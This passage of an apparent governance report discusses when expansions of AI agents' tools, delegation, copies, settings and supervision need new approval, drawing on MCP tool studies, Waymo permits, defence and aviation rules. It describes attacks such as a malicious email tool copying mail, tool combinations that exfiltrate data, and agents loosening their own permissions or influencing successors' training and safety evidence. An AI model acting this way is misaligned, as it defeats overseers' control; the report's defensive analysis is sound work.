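| Trust context | It saves text from a web page as a rule to follow in future | Track where the text came from and limit what the agent can save |
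| Enforcement | Someone turns off its activity log | Stop the agent until someone with higher authority approves |

The "capability" class covers tools, connections and credentials, not the model's skill. The classes overlap. For example, saving a web page's text as a rule changes both the trust context and the control state. The classes work best as a checklist of what to watch. Whether a change is major depends on the ceiling and on what the approvers have allowed in advance.

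Changes are especially easy to miss when a tool starts behaving differently under the same name, or when a task becomes more consequential while every component stays the same.

### When a tool changes but its name does not

In 2025 someone published a software package called postmark-mcp, which impersonated the email company Postmark. According to Postmark's *Security Alert*, the impostor built trust over 15 versions, then added code in version 1.0.16 that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. A company that had approved "the Postmark email tool" would have seen the same name on its list of approved tools before and after the update.

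Ordinary updates can also expand what a tool can do. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) studied tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Each tool has a schema that defines the inputs it accepts. In one update, a tool for running commands gained an input that lets the agent choose which program interprets the command. Old requests still worked, so a compatibility check would have found no problem. But the same command can do different things in different interpreters, so a company's rules about which commands are safe might no longer hold.

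The study covered 604 releases of 39 packages and found 580 changes to tools' inputs that kept every old request valid. Of these, 412 widened what the agent could enter. At least 76 added or widened an input that matters for authority, such as one that controls where data goes. Most of the 76 came from a few packages, so the study shows that such changes happen but not how common they are in general.

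An organisation can't assume that its software will require new approval when a tool's inputs widen. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products that run or check agents, and none of the six whose behaviour they could determine did so. They also counted how many approval requests different rules would have produced for the tools in their sample.

| When to ask for new approval | Requests | What the rule misses |
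|---|---|---|
| The tool's description or inputs change | 2,004 | New behaviour behind an unchanged definition |
| The inputs change | 1,197 | The same, plus new behaviour that arrives with only a new description |
| The inputs widen, or the check can't tell | 645 | The same, plus new behaviour that arrives with narrower inputs |
| Old requests might stop working | 617 | All 412 compatible changes that widened the inputs |

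The last two rules produce almost the same number of requests, but for different changes. For deciding who must approve an update, the 645 requests are clearly the better use of people's time.

None of the four rules detects when a tool's behaviour changes but its definition doesn't, and fixing the version number doesn't prevent this. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 59 real tools repeatedly over eleven weeks and found that seven changed their responses although the version stayed the same. They propose recording a tool's responses to a set of test requests at approval, then repeating a random selection of those requests later and comparing the results.

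This works only if a test request triggers the altered behaviour and the response shows it. A tool that secretly copies an email can still return the usual "sent" message. The organisation therefore also needs limits outside the tool. For example, if an agent only emails staff, a mail server that refuses outside addresses would block a hidden copy sent to an outsider.

### When a task becomes more consequential

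Suppose the coding agent has finished its tests and an engineer types "looks good, release it". Nobody has edited the agent, its tools or its permissions. The release will still go through if an administrator once gave the agent an account with release rights because that was quicker than creating a restricted one. Zhang and Zhang consider this the clearest case that monitoring an agent's tools will miss. A review triggered only by a proposed change will miss it too, because nobody thinks of the instruction as a change.

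An agent takes a similar step when it goes from drafting a message to sending it, or from comparing prices to buying. Software can have difficulty recognising these steps. As Shi and DiFranzo point out, a browser's records may show that an agent pressed a button labelled "submit" but not that this started a formal process. Someone who knows the process has to mark where the consequences change.

The mandate should name the phases the agent may enter, and each phase should have its own credentials, so that an agent in the testing phase cannot release anything. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with such a boundary, in which agents help scientists write and run large computations on shared machines. An agent may edit the project's files freely, but it always needs the user's confirmation to submit the computation, even if the user has turned off confirmation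 for routine commands.

If the approvers have already included releases in the mandate, moving from testing to release needs only this kind of ordinary confirmation. Otherwise, the instruction to release is a major change that the engineer can't authorise alone.

### Judging tools in combination

Two tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read private mail and open web pages can send the contents of the mail to any website by putting the text in the address of a page it requests, even if its web access is meant to be read-only.

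An agent with n tools has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Reviewing every combination of tools would be impractical, but reviewers can check combinations of effects instead. The danger comes from these, and there are far fewer kinds of effect than tools.

Let E be the set of effects that the agent's current tools allow, and N the set that a new tool would allow. The approvers keep a short list of forbidden combinations, such as "read private data and send data out". The new tool completes a forbidden combination F if

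F ⊆ E ∪ N, but F ⊄ E.

This condition means that the agent would have every effect in F with the new tool but lacks at least one now. If the list has ten combinations, each new tool needs ten checks, whether the agent already has five tools or 500. The test also catches combinations spread over three or more tools, which reviewing tools in pairs would miss.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a checker of this kind in *When Safe Skills Collide*. It covers skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, and uses eight kinds of access and ten forbidden combinations. Of 1,520 public skills, 651 were safe on their own by this standard, and the checker flagged 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs of these. After a human review of 200 sample cases, the researchers estimated that only about 18% of the flagged combinations were real risks, or roughly 4% of all pairs.

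If ten tools had the same rates, the checker would flag about ten of the 45 pairs, of which perhaps two would be real problems. A technical reviewer should therefore look at the flags before they reach the approvers. The false alarms are a nuisance, but reviewing one skill at a time would have missed all the real risks.

The danger also depends on the model. The researchers gave several models skills that let them download and run a file, then asked them to do so. Claude Haiku 4.5 downloaded the file in response to all 39 direct requests and ran it in 36 cases. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. A dangerous combination of tools can therefore go unnoticed with a cautious model until somebody replaces the model, so the checks should be based on the assumption that the agent will use any tool it has.

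The company can still approve a tool that would create a forbidden combination if it restricts how the agent uses it. It could limit the web connection to a few of its own servers, so that the agent couldn't send mail to strangers. It could also control the order in which the agent uses its tools. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a policy that lets an agent query a database or update an outside project page, but blocks an update after a query if it would send records out.

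*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a list of permitted destinations to each piece of data. When an agent combines several pieces, for example by summarising them, the result may go only to destinations permitted for every piece. In tests on 82 tasks with five models, this cut the success rate of attacks from 25–68% to at most 4.8%, and the agents still completed at least 96% of legitimate tasks. The method depends on accurate descriptions of the tools and works only for data movements that the software can detect.

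### Delegating to other agents

Letting an agent start other agents can increase how much they can do in total, even if each new agent can do only what the first one can. Suppose an agent with a $100 daily limit may start three sub-agents, each of those may start three more, and each of those another three. That makes 39 sub-agents. If each has its own $100 limit, the group can spend $4,000 a day instead of $100. Limits on money, messages and computing should therefore apply to the whole group.

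Tomašev and colleagues suggest separate permissions for the authority an agent may pass to its sub-agents. For instance, an agent may be good at comparing suppliers but unable to judge whether another company's agent can be trusted with the price list. Such an agent could need an outside check before it delegates.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving an agent a short-lived identity with permissions for one task, instead of all of its user's permissions. This limits the damage if someone takes control of the agent, and the records show which task led to each action.

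Delegation can also undo the separation of tools. If one agent reads private mail and another has the web connection, neither can disclose the mail on its own, but they can together if they exchange messages. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking at the design stage how the permissions of an organisation's agents combine. In the test above, E should therefore include the effects available to every agent with which this one can share information.

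Letting an agent delegate for the first time should count as a major change. So should letting sub-agents delegate further, using an outside company's agents, or letting sub-agents take actions that the approvers had reserved for the parent. Once the approvers have agreed to a pattern, such as up to three read-only sub-agents that use the same model and share the parent's limits, starting a sub-agent that fits the pattern is ordinary use of the mandate.

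Delegating the review of an agent's work to another agent is a bad idea. Gekker and colleagues warn that two agents trained on similar data may miss the same problems and be fooled by the same malicious text. If two people each miss 10% of dangerous requests and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. Two agents that each miss 10% and make identical mistakes will still miss 10% together. Replacing a human reviewer with an agent is therefore a major change, even if the number of reviewers stays the same.

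### Access to the agent's own permissions, instructions and memory

If a support agent may issue refunds of up to $50 but can also edit the file that contains the limit, its real limit is whatever number it can write there. Anyone who gives an agent write access to its own permission settings has in effect approved every mandate those settings could allow. Granting such access should therefore always count as a major change, even if the settings are the same the next day. It also makes the ceiling unreliable, because the ceiling works only if the agent can't alter the software that enforces it.

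Sorting by effect could miss this case if staff look only at the action, because editing a text file is local and easy to reverse, and would normally count as one of the mildest changes. Staff need to ask what the file controls. An agent could also misuse the access without bad intentions. It might loosen a setting because the setting blocks its task, or because a web page contains a hidden instruction to do so.

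Agents in Pegasus AI Studio may edit files in the user's project and data folders without asking, but they always need confirmation to write anywhere else in the user's home folder. Thareja and colleagues explain that such a write could change the agent's permissions. The rule covers more than the settings file because an agent could also change its permissions indirectly, for example through a script that runs whenever the user opens a command line.

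The Studio's evaluation consists of case studies that its developers chose. These cases show that the rule works as designed but don't measure how much harm it prevents. Confirmation also comes from only one user. Where several people must approve a mandate, the agent should normally have no write access to its settings. It can draft changes for others to approve and apply.

One exception that seems reasonable is to let an agent ask separate software to remove a permission the agent no longer needs. The software could apply the request after checking that the change only narrows the mandate, and the agent would still have no direct access to the settings.

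Instructions and memory are harder, because an agent that can't remember anything is much less useful. Zhang and Zhang suggest asking whether stored content can influence a later action the mandate controls. A note that a test takes four minutes to run probably can't do much harm, but a note that "changes from this contractor need no security check" can, especially if the agent copied it from the contractor's own message.

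The approvers could therefore treat a new memory feature as a major change and then pre-approve ordinary entries within limits. The agent might be allowed to store facts about its work but not rules about whom to trust or which checks to skip, though software won't always tell a fact from a rule correctly. Text from outsiders would carry a label showing its source. Write access to the agent's standing instructions is riskier still, and granting it should require the approvers' consent unless a person reviews each edit before it takes effect.

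### Pre-approved families of tools

One objection is that these approval requirements will make agents useless. Much of an agent's value comes from connecting it to whatever a task requires. A team that has to wait a week for approval to add a tool that searches the company's manuals will either give up or, as Gekker and colleagues warn, find a way around the rule.

The objection is right about reviewing every tool, but the approvers can review a family of tools once. Google's Chrome browser does something similar with extensions, the small programs that add features to it. In Lobanov's *Extension new permissions* (2025), a discussion on a forum for extension developers, Oliver Dunk explains that Chrome asks the user to approve most new permissions that carry a warning, unless the user has already agreed to something broader. However, one broad approval can prevent many later requests, so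 the boundaries of a family need as much care as a ceiling.

For the coding agent, the approvers might define a family of reference tools. A new tool would belong to it if it meets all these conditions:

- It can only read, and its credentials enforce this.
- The data contains no customer records or passwords, and only employees can write it.
- It connects only to the company's own servers.
- It completes no forbidden combination with the effects the agent already has.
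- The mandate names its exact version, and any update that widens its inputs needs a fresh check against these conditions.

A tool that searches the engineering department's manuals would qualify, so the team could add it the same day. A tool that searches public programming websites would not, because strangers write the text and the connection could carry the company's code out. If the team offered to search nightly copies of those websites on a company server instead, the searches could no longer carry code out, but strangers would still have written the text, so the request would go to the approvers. If they decide that the copies are safe enough, perhaps after limiting them to the official manuals of a few programming languages, they can define a second family so that later requests of that kind won't need their approval.

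## More users, new settings and less supervision

A company can also use the agent more widely without changing its model, tools or permissions. It can run more copies, let more people use them, move the agent to a new kind of setting, or stop checking each action before it happens. Companies often make all these changes together when a trial goes well, but each needs its own limit.

### Counting all the copies

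Suppose a purchasing agent may commit up to £5,000 a day. If the company runs 200 copies and each has its own limit, together they can commit £1 million a day. For n copies with a limit of c each, the total exposure is

X = n × c.

The set definition of an expansion does not count this growth, because it applies to single actions and the first copy could have placed any order that the 200th places. The approvers can account for the growth by comparing what the agents could do in a whole day. Together, 200 copies could commit £1 million in a day, which one copy could not.

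The need for approval should therefore depend on the total limit across all copies. If it depended on each copy's limit, raising a single copy's limit from £5,000 to £6,000 would need approval, but going from one copy to 200 would not. The simplest remedy, as with sub-agents, is for software to enforce a shared limit across all copies, such as £50,000 a day. Staff can then add copies without raising the amount at risk. Records read and changes to live systems need shared limits too.

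The time it takes someone to notice a problem matters as much as the number of copies. If a company moves from daily to weekly checks of the orders, 200 copies can commit £5 million over five working days before anyone looks, instead of £1 million in one day.

Adding users is a slightly different change, because it doesn't have to add copies of the agent. Each new user can give the agent instructions, and new users ask for things the first ones never tried. Four hundred colleagues who received an email about a coding agent do not know where it goes wrong, whereas the 12 engineers who helped set it up probably do. The mandate already lists the permitted users, so adding more expands it even under the original definition.

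### Why copies fail together

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis entered the same closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame, California. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* quotes the company as saying that there were no injuries or collisions. Human drivers make this mistake too, but they differ in eyesight, habits and caution, so a second driver has a fair chance of noticing what the first one missed. Cars that run the same software are more likely to repeat the error.

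Copies of an AI agent share a model and usually have the same instructions and tools, so a faulty update reaches all of them. If they all read the same supplier's website, a malicious instruction hidden there also reaches every copy.

Suppose each of the 200 purchasing agents has a 1% daily chance of wasting its whole £5,000. The table compares copies that fail independently with copies that always fail together.

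| | Independent failures | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily loss | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Chance of a day without any loss | 13% | 99% |
| Chance of losing more than £40,000 in a day | About 0.02% | 1% |
| Loss on a bad day | A few tens of thousands of pounds | £1 million |

The average loss is the same, but the company with shared failures loses £1 million on three or four days a year. It also gets much less warning, because if it ran all 200 copies in a 30-day trial, it would have a 74% chance of seeing no losses.

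Real groups of agents fall somewhere in between. Let ρ be the correlation between the failures of any two copies, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always fail together. Judged by how much the average loss per copy varies from day to day, n copies spread risk as well as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 200 copies are worth about 9.6 independent copies, and 400 are worth about 9.8. Doubling the number of copies doubles the exposure but hardly spreads the risk any further.

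A company can lower the correlation by updating a few copies first and the rest a week later, or by running some of them on a different developer's model. It also needs a way to stop every copy at once.

### The case for wide use

When little is at stake, wide use can make an agent safer because rare mistakes show up sooner. Suppose an agent that summarises meetings makes a particular mistake once in 10,000 summaries. One cautious user who asks for 20 summaries a day would wait 500 working days, on average, to see it, so a company that gave the agent only to that person would probably still not know about the problem a year later. A thousand such users would see it in half a day, on average, and each mistake would do little harm.

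This argument depends on someone noticing the mistakes, and on small mistakes not adding up to a serious one. Scattered errors across a thousand summaries are a nuisance, but if all thousand leave out the same safety warning, the whole company may miss it. Running more copies also won't reveal a fault any sooner if it depends on the date, such as an agent mishandling the end of the tax year.

The approvers can get most of the benefit by agreeing to several stages in one decision. They might allow ten purchasing agents at first, then 50, then 200, all under the shared limit of £50,000 a day, with a pass mark for each step. Moving to the next stage would then be a minor change. Raising the shared limit would be a major change. So would moving the agents to work that the trial did not cover, because the company collected its evidence in a different setting.

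### Approval tied to a setting: driverless cars

California's permits for driverless cars show how to write a setting into an approval. A permit covers an "operational design domain", which describes the places, roads and conditions in which the manufacturer designed its cars to drive themselves. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the 2026 rules of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, a manufacturer must apply to amend its permit before it makes any of seven changes:

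- a different level of automation;
- a new type of road;
- a top speed more than 15 miles per hour above the approved one;
- a new geographic area;
- removing a restricted condition, such as fog;
- a new make or model of vehicle;
- different days or hours of operation.

The manufacturer may not put the change into service until the DMV approves it. The application must include an updated safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the cars are safe. For an ordinary car, the manufacturer must also have driven at least 25,000 autonomous test miles on public roads throughout the intended domain, half as many as for a first permit. It must give local authorities written notice, certify that it has designed the cars so that they cannot drive themselves outside that domain, and describe how a car reacts if it is outside it.

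Most items on the list are questions of fact, but the number of cars is not on it. A company could go from 100 cars to 1,000 in a DMV-approved area without amending its permit, although the DMV can order it to reduce its fleet if problems arise. That may be reasonable for collisions, which should increase roughly in line with the miles driven. It is less reasonable for failures that hit many cars at once, because several hundred stalled cars can block a city, while one holds up a lane.

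San Diego's public transport agency raised this kind of concern when Waymo asked to expand. The DMV had approved a larger area and a new vehicle, the Ojai, on 21 November 2025. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) notes that its description of the domain has not changed since March 2025, apart from the geographic areas. Stating what has changed and what hasn't makes a proposed expansion much easier to review.

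Waymo also needed approval from the state's utilities commission to carry paying passengers in the new areas. The commission has its own trigger, a change that would "materially affect the approaches" in the company's passenger safety plan. Waymo filed a revised plan in January 2026. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the transport agency objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco as an example. It also argued that the service would harm taxi firms and that cities should have a say.

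The commission's staff rejected the protest without deciding whether these concerns were justified. They could consider only whether the passenger plan met existing requirements, and they said road safety was a matter for the DMV. But they asked Waymo for more detail about children travelling alone and about protecting riders during major disruptions. They approved the plan on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's approval.

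Two approvals can still leave gaps in the review if each body considers only its own question. An organisation that asks its security team and its legal team to approve a new setting should also decide who represents the people the agent will affect there.

Three months later the DMV removed part of the domain by barring Waymo from the state's freeways as of 11 November 2026. This followed the incident near Burlingame and another in which a car tried to get past police who were slowing traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five US areas where it offered them, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), but continued rides on ordinary streets.

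Waymo claims that its cars have 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers do. Even if that is right, an average over all its driverless miles is weak evidence of how safe the cars are in construction zones on freeways. Because the domain was written down, the DMV could remove the type of road where the problem occurred and leave the rest of the service running. An organisation whose mandate lets an agent "assist customers", with no further detail, would find it hard to withdraw part of that permission.

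### Autonomous weapons: purpose, target and supervision

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires something close to multi-party approval for weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. According to Army Recognition, senior officials must review any such weapon that is not exempt before the department develops or deploys it, in addition to the testing that every weapon undergoes.

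The Department of Defense first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires three officials to approve a weapon before formal development starts: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three officials must approve it again before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

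The exemptions cover four kinds of system:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend a staffed base, ship or vehicle against incoming objects, such as missiles, when the attack is too fast or too large for people to handle;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects;
- systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as some kinds of jamming.

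These exemptions depend on what the weapon is for, what it may attack and whether a person supervises it. A gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship is exempt if an operator supervises it. Using the same gun against people on shore, or without the operator, would require the senior review even if nobody had altered the gun.

An approved weapon must go back for review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Countermeasures are unusual on this list because an opponent can change them without the department doing anything. An organisation could similarly record which kinds of attack it expects on its agent. If machine learning changes a weapon's behaviour, the department must retest the weapon, but the three officials need not meet unless the difference is substantial. "Substantially"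 has the same weakness as "appreciable" in the aircraft rules.

This text may change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego warned against a revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July, and argued for tighter definitions instead of a complete rewrite. A yearly review is sensible for a field that moves this fast, but it can weaken the conditions that require approval as easily as strengthen them.

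### Writing a domain for an office agent

Suppose an electronics shop's AI support agent can answer questions and refund up to $50. The company then buys a chain of pharmacies and uses the agent there with the same tools and refund limit. Customers now ask it whether they can take two medicines together. A wrong answer could kill someone rather than cost them a few dollars for the wrong cable, and the refund limit doesn't reduce that risk.

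The shop's approvers could have defined the domain as questions about electronics from adult customers in one country while a supervisor is on duty. The pharmacies would then clearly fall outside it. Like the driverless cars, the agent needs a safe way to stop when a conversation leaves the domain, perhaps by handing it to a person. Software won't recognise every such conversation, so the company should test the agent on difficult examples before relying on it.

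An arrangement that works in one setting can also be wrong in another. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as banking, defence and telecommunications. They propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that an organisation can trust a system only as far as its agents' authority fits the checks and oversight around them. Giving agents too much authority for those checks is dangerous, they suggest, and giving them too little wastes effort. If they are right, a proposal to move an agent to a new setting should describe both the work and the supervision available there.

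### From confirming each action to checking afterwards

When a company switches from having a person confirm each payment to having someone review the payments the next morning, the agent can now complete a payment that nobody has seen, even if its list of permissions stays the same. The switch is therefore an expansion under the set definition. It is also a major change under the draft test, because it loosens a check on which the approval depends.

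The change matters more when people can't undo the agent's mistakes. Let q be the share of mistakes that a reviewer catches and r the share of the damage that the company can repair after the action. Compared with no review, the fraction of the damage that remains is 1 − q if the reviewer checks before the action and 1 − qr if the reviewer checks afterwards.

If the reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes, checking supplier payments beforehand leaves 20% of the damage. Checking them afterwards leaves 60%, because the company might recover only half the money. Edits to a draft with a saved history can be almost fully undone, so checking before or after is about equally safe. Checking afterwards may even be better for drafts, because the reviewer can look at the finished work without constant interruptions.

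Confirmations also protect less than they seem to if people approve them without checking. The testers of Claude Code mentioned earlier stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, 86% of the damage still happens, so a team that dropped confirmations would lose little protection, and a careful review afterwards might well work better. A team that wants to drop them should therefore measure how many planted mistakes its reviewers catch now and include the figure in its proposal.

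Shi and DiFranzo argue that when people stop watching each step, the work of checking moves to the permissions, records, stopping points and repair procedures around the agent. They would have people check actions that are hard to reverse, and also step in when the agent is very uncertain or when an action affects anyone other than the user. They also warn that the agent may write the summary that people use to judge its work. Of the 63 sources in their sample, only six made clear where the agent stops for a check, and only four showed whether the judge of the result is independent of the agent.

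Users tend to give up confirmations as they gain experience. Anthropic's February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any confirmations in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. This suggests many of them had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. However, people who reach 750 sessions may have been comfortable with autonomy from the start, so the figures don't prove that experience leads users to give up confirmations.

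Turning off confirmations may be sensible for an individual who understands the tool. But across an organisation, the share of sessions without confirmations can double without anybody proposing a change. The organisation should stop individual users from turning off confirmations themselves, and let them ask to do so for kinds of work where mistakes are easy to repair. It should also record how long reviewers take, because supervision changes when a reviewer starts approving in ten seconds what used to take ten minutes. A test applied only to proposed changes will not catch these gradual shifts.

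### Use inside AI companies

Rules that take effect when a company releases a product don't cover how the company uses it before then. An AI developer can use a new model internally for weeks or months before customers see it. Few people use the model during that time, but the setting may be the most sensitive one it will ever work in. Anthropic's scaling policy notes that a model used widely inside an AI company could have the opportunity to manipulate how its successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge their safety.

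The version of the policy in force from July 2026 therefore includes a trigger based on how a model is used. Anthropic's regular risk reports must cover any internal model that meets the test of greater risk described earlier, and any model the company deploys internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" automatically meets that test. A model can fit that description without being more capable than the last one, because the company runs many copies and stops supervising them closely.

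This is a good trigger because it combines scale with supervision, but it does not require anyone to approve the deployment beforehand. The reports come out every three to six months. If Anthropic starts using such a model between two reports, it must explain in the next one how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Normally only the chief executive and the safety officer need to approve a report, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

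The wording also leaves room for judgement. A company that runs 500 research agents and has one person skim their results every Friday could say that the research is not fully autonomous. Approvers who want a more definite rule could limit the hours of work that agents may accumulate before a person reviews it. Twenty agents running unattended for a 60-hour weekend produce 1,200 hours of unreviewed work, and 500 agents produce the same amount in under two and a half hours. A 1,000-hour limit would require a review in both cases, even if the company said the research was not fully autonomous.

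## Small expansions that add up

Under the draft test, an expansion can bypass the approvers only if it is on the pre-approved list. Suppose one entry on that list lets staff raise a purchasing agent's daily spending limit by up to 10% at a time. The limit starts at $10,000, and a manager raises it by 9% every month. After a year, the limit is $28,127. Every increase complied with the entry, but the approvers never considered whether the agent should be able to spend nearly three times as much.

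### Why a limit on each step does not limit the total

If every change raises a limit by a fraction r, then n changes multiply it by

(1 + r)^n.

Twelve increases of 9% multiply the limit by 2.8, and 27 multiply it by ten. A stricter threshold only slows the growth. If the entry allowed increases of up to 5% at a time, 24 increases of 4.5% would still multiply the limit by 2.9.

The problem is that staff compare each increase with the limit just before it, and that limit rises every time. In the twelfth month, a request to raise the limit from $25,804 to $28,127 looks as modest as the first one did.

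The same thing can happen without percentages. An agent that gains one repository a week has 52 more after a year, although every request was for one. Growth can also spread across several limits, and someone who checks each limit separately may find only increases below 10%. If a company raises the maximum payment, the number of payments per day and the number of copies of the agent by 9% each, the most that all the copies together can spend in a day rises by 29.5%.

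### Deliberate splitting and unplanned drift

A manager who wants a $28,000 limit and expects awkward questions from the approvers might deliberately split the increase into twelve requests. The requests then have a common purpose and probably come from the same person.

A mandate can expand without anyone planning it. One manager raises the AI system's spending limit in November to buy stock for Christmas. Another raises it in March because a supplier has put up its prices, and a third raises it in June after an urgent order fails. Each manager has an honest reason, but none of them decided how much the limit should rise in total.

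Limits also tend to drift upwards, because people complain when a limit blocks their work, but a limit that is too high inconveniences nobody until something goes wrong. If cuts were as common as increases, they would largely cancel out.

A rule against splitting requests applies only to the first manager, because it requires evidence that the requests belong together. To stop drift, the organisation has to add up changes regardless of intent.

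### How aviation came to count earlier changes

American aviation once avoided this problem with a strict rule. Until the early 1940s, a manufacturer that wanted to put a different engine in an aircraft had to apply for a new type certificate and meet the safety standards then in force. This was not a great burden while the standards changed slowly. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (1997) explains that once they began to change faster, the requirement could discourage manufacturers from altering an aircraft at all, even to make it safer. The FAA's predecessor therefore began requiring a new certificate only for extensive changes.

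Over the following decades, manufacturers increasingly modified old designs, partly because new ones had become very expensive. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000), the final version of the rule proposed in 1997, notes that some aircraft then in production had evolved from models certified 25 years earlier, though each model might differ little from the one before it. These aircraft didn't have to meet all the current standards. The FAA didn't call them unsafe, and said that in practice they had features addressing the intent of most of those standards. But when a series of changes had produced an essentially new aircraft, the FAA wanted it to be about as safe as a comparable new design.

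Before the 2000 rule, the FAA had to show that the old standards were inadequate for a change. Now the manufacturer has to meet the latest standards or show that it qualifies for an exception. The rule also covers supplemental type certificates, which firms other than the original manufacturer can use to modify an aircraft. The FAA included them partly so that nobody could use them to avoid the newer standards. An organisation with AI agents needs the same precaution if, for example, the finance team sets spending limits while the IT team grants access to data. Both teams' changes should go into one record.

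The FAA's 2016 guidance gives an example of how to count earlier changes. A manufacturer proposes to increase an aircraft's weight by 5%, having already increased it by 4% and by 3% without updating the applicable safety standards either time. The FAA therefore treats the proposal as an increase of about 12%.

The sum includes only earlier changes whose effects accumulate, such as successive increases in weight, thrust or fuselage length. The sum restarts when the manufacturer updates the standards for the area the new change affects, but not after an unrelated change. The industry committee's 2024 report to the FAA gives the example of an aircraft that gains 9% in weight to carry an extra row of seats, then gets new cockpit displays, then gains another 10%. The manufacturer may name the version with the new displays as the one it is modifying, but the weight increase to consider is still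 19%.

Small changes can also add up until an old exception is no longer appropriate. In another of the FAA's examples, an aircraft has gone through two successor models while one standard, on how well the structure tolerates damage, has stayed at its original version. When the manufacturer proposes to change the latest model, it has to consider the combined effect of both earlier redesigns and whether that standard now needs updating. Similarly, if approvers excused an AI agent from keeping detailed logs when it could only draft emails, they should reconsider the exception once it can send them, even if each step in between was small.

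The guidance has separate rules for planned sequences. A manufacturer that plans to make a change in stages must describe every stage in its first application, and the FAA classifies the whole plan. If the FAA later finds that an application belongs to a sequence, it can reconsider its earlier classification. These rules address the splitting of one change into several, while the 12% calculation also covers gradual drift.

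In 2012 the FAA amended the rule so that a manufacturer has to prove compliance only for "the change and areas affected by the change" instead of for the whole product. Canada's regulator worried that people would then judge changes one by one and ignore their total effect. The FAA replied in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) that the amendment affected only how much the manufacturer has to prove, and that it would still judge a change's significance in the context of all relevant earlier ones. Approvers of an AI mandate can likewise re-examine only the parts that a change affects, while measuring the total change from a much earlier version of the mandate.

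### The reference type design

The aviation rule has a gap. The count restarts for one area at a time, so a manufacturer could renew an aircraft piece by piece for decades without anyone assessing the whole aircraft. The requirement to apply for a new type certificate after very extensive changes should prevent this, but the guidance was unclear about what to compare the aircraft with. According to the committee's 2024 report, people had historically compared it with the version the manufacturer was about to modify. The international aviation authorities said the intended comparison was with the original design, or with a later one that had gone through a complete assessment.

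In the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), aviation authorities from the United States, the EU, Canada, Brazil, China and Japan proposed comparing a changed design with a "reference type design", normally the design that first received the certificate. A manufacturer could establish a later reference only by showing that the whole aircraft met every standard in force when the manufacturer applied, without exceptions.

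The committee wrote in 2024 that it was "generally not in favor" of a reference that differed from the version being modified. It thought the main criterion should be how much of the proof of compliance must be redone after a change. It also feared that the proposal would discourage manufacturers from making changes that require a complete assessment. Finally, it pointed out that a manufacturer may develop several models in an aircraft family from different starting points, so a single reference for all of them could make further development uneconomic.

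The committee was also concerned that many existing aircraft would already be near or past the threshold for a new certificate on the day the rule took effect. It asked for a five-year transition, and for permission to enlarge such aircraft by up to another 10% in characteristics such as weight, thrust and wing area. This is a fair argument for a transition, because manufacturers had invested under the old interpretation. It also shows how much designs can change when nobody compares them with a fixed point.

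In July 2026 the committee revised its position in the addendum for the FAA, which applies only if the agency decides to go ahead. In 2024 it had wanted a new reference to be able to keep some older standards. It now accepts that the whole aircraft must meet a single edition of the standards, the one in force when the manufacturer originally applied to certify that version. A certificate could have several references, and a manufacturer could request a new one with a change or afterwards.

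In one of the committee's examples, an aircraft meets the chosen edition except for three requirements, where it still follows older versions. The manufacturer makes two further changes to meet those three, and the result can then become a reference. If some of the original test evidence no longer exists, the manufacturer has to recreate it.

This is a good model for the full review of an AI agent. The reviewers should examine the whole mandate, including the parts nobody has changed for years, and resolve the exceptions instead of carrying them forward. They will also need the old tests in a form they can rerun.

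### Internal models at banks and insurers

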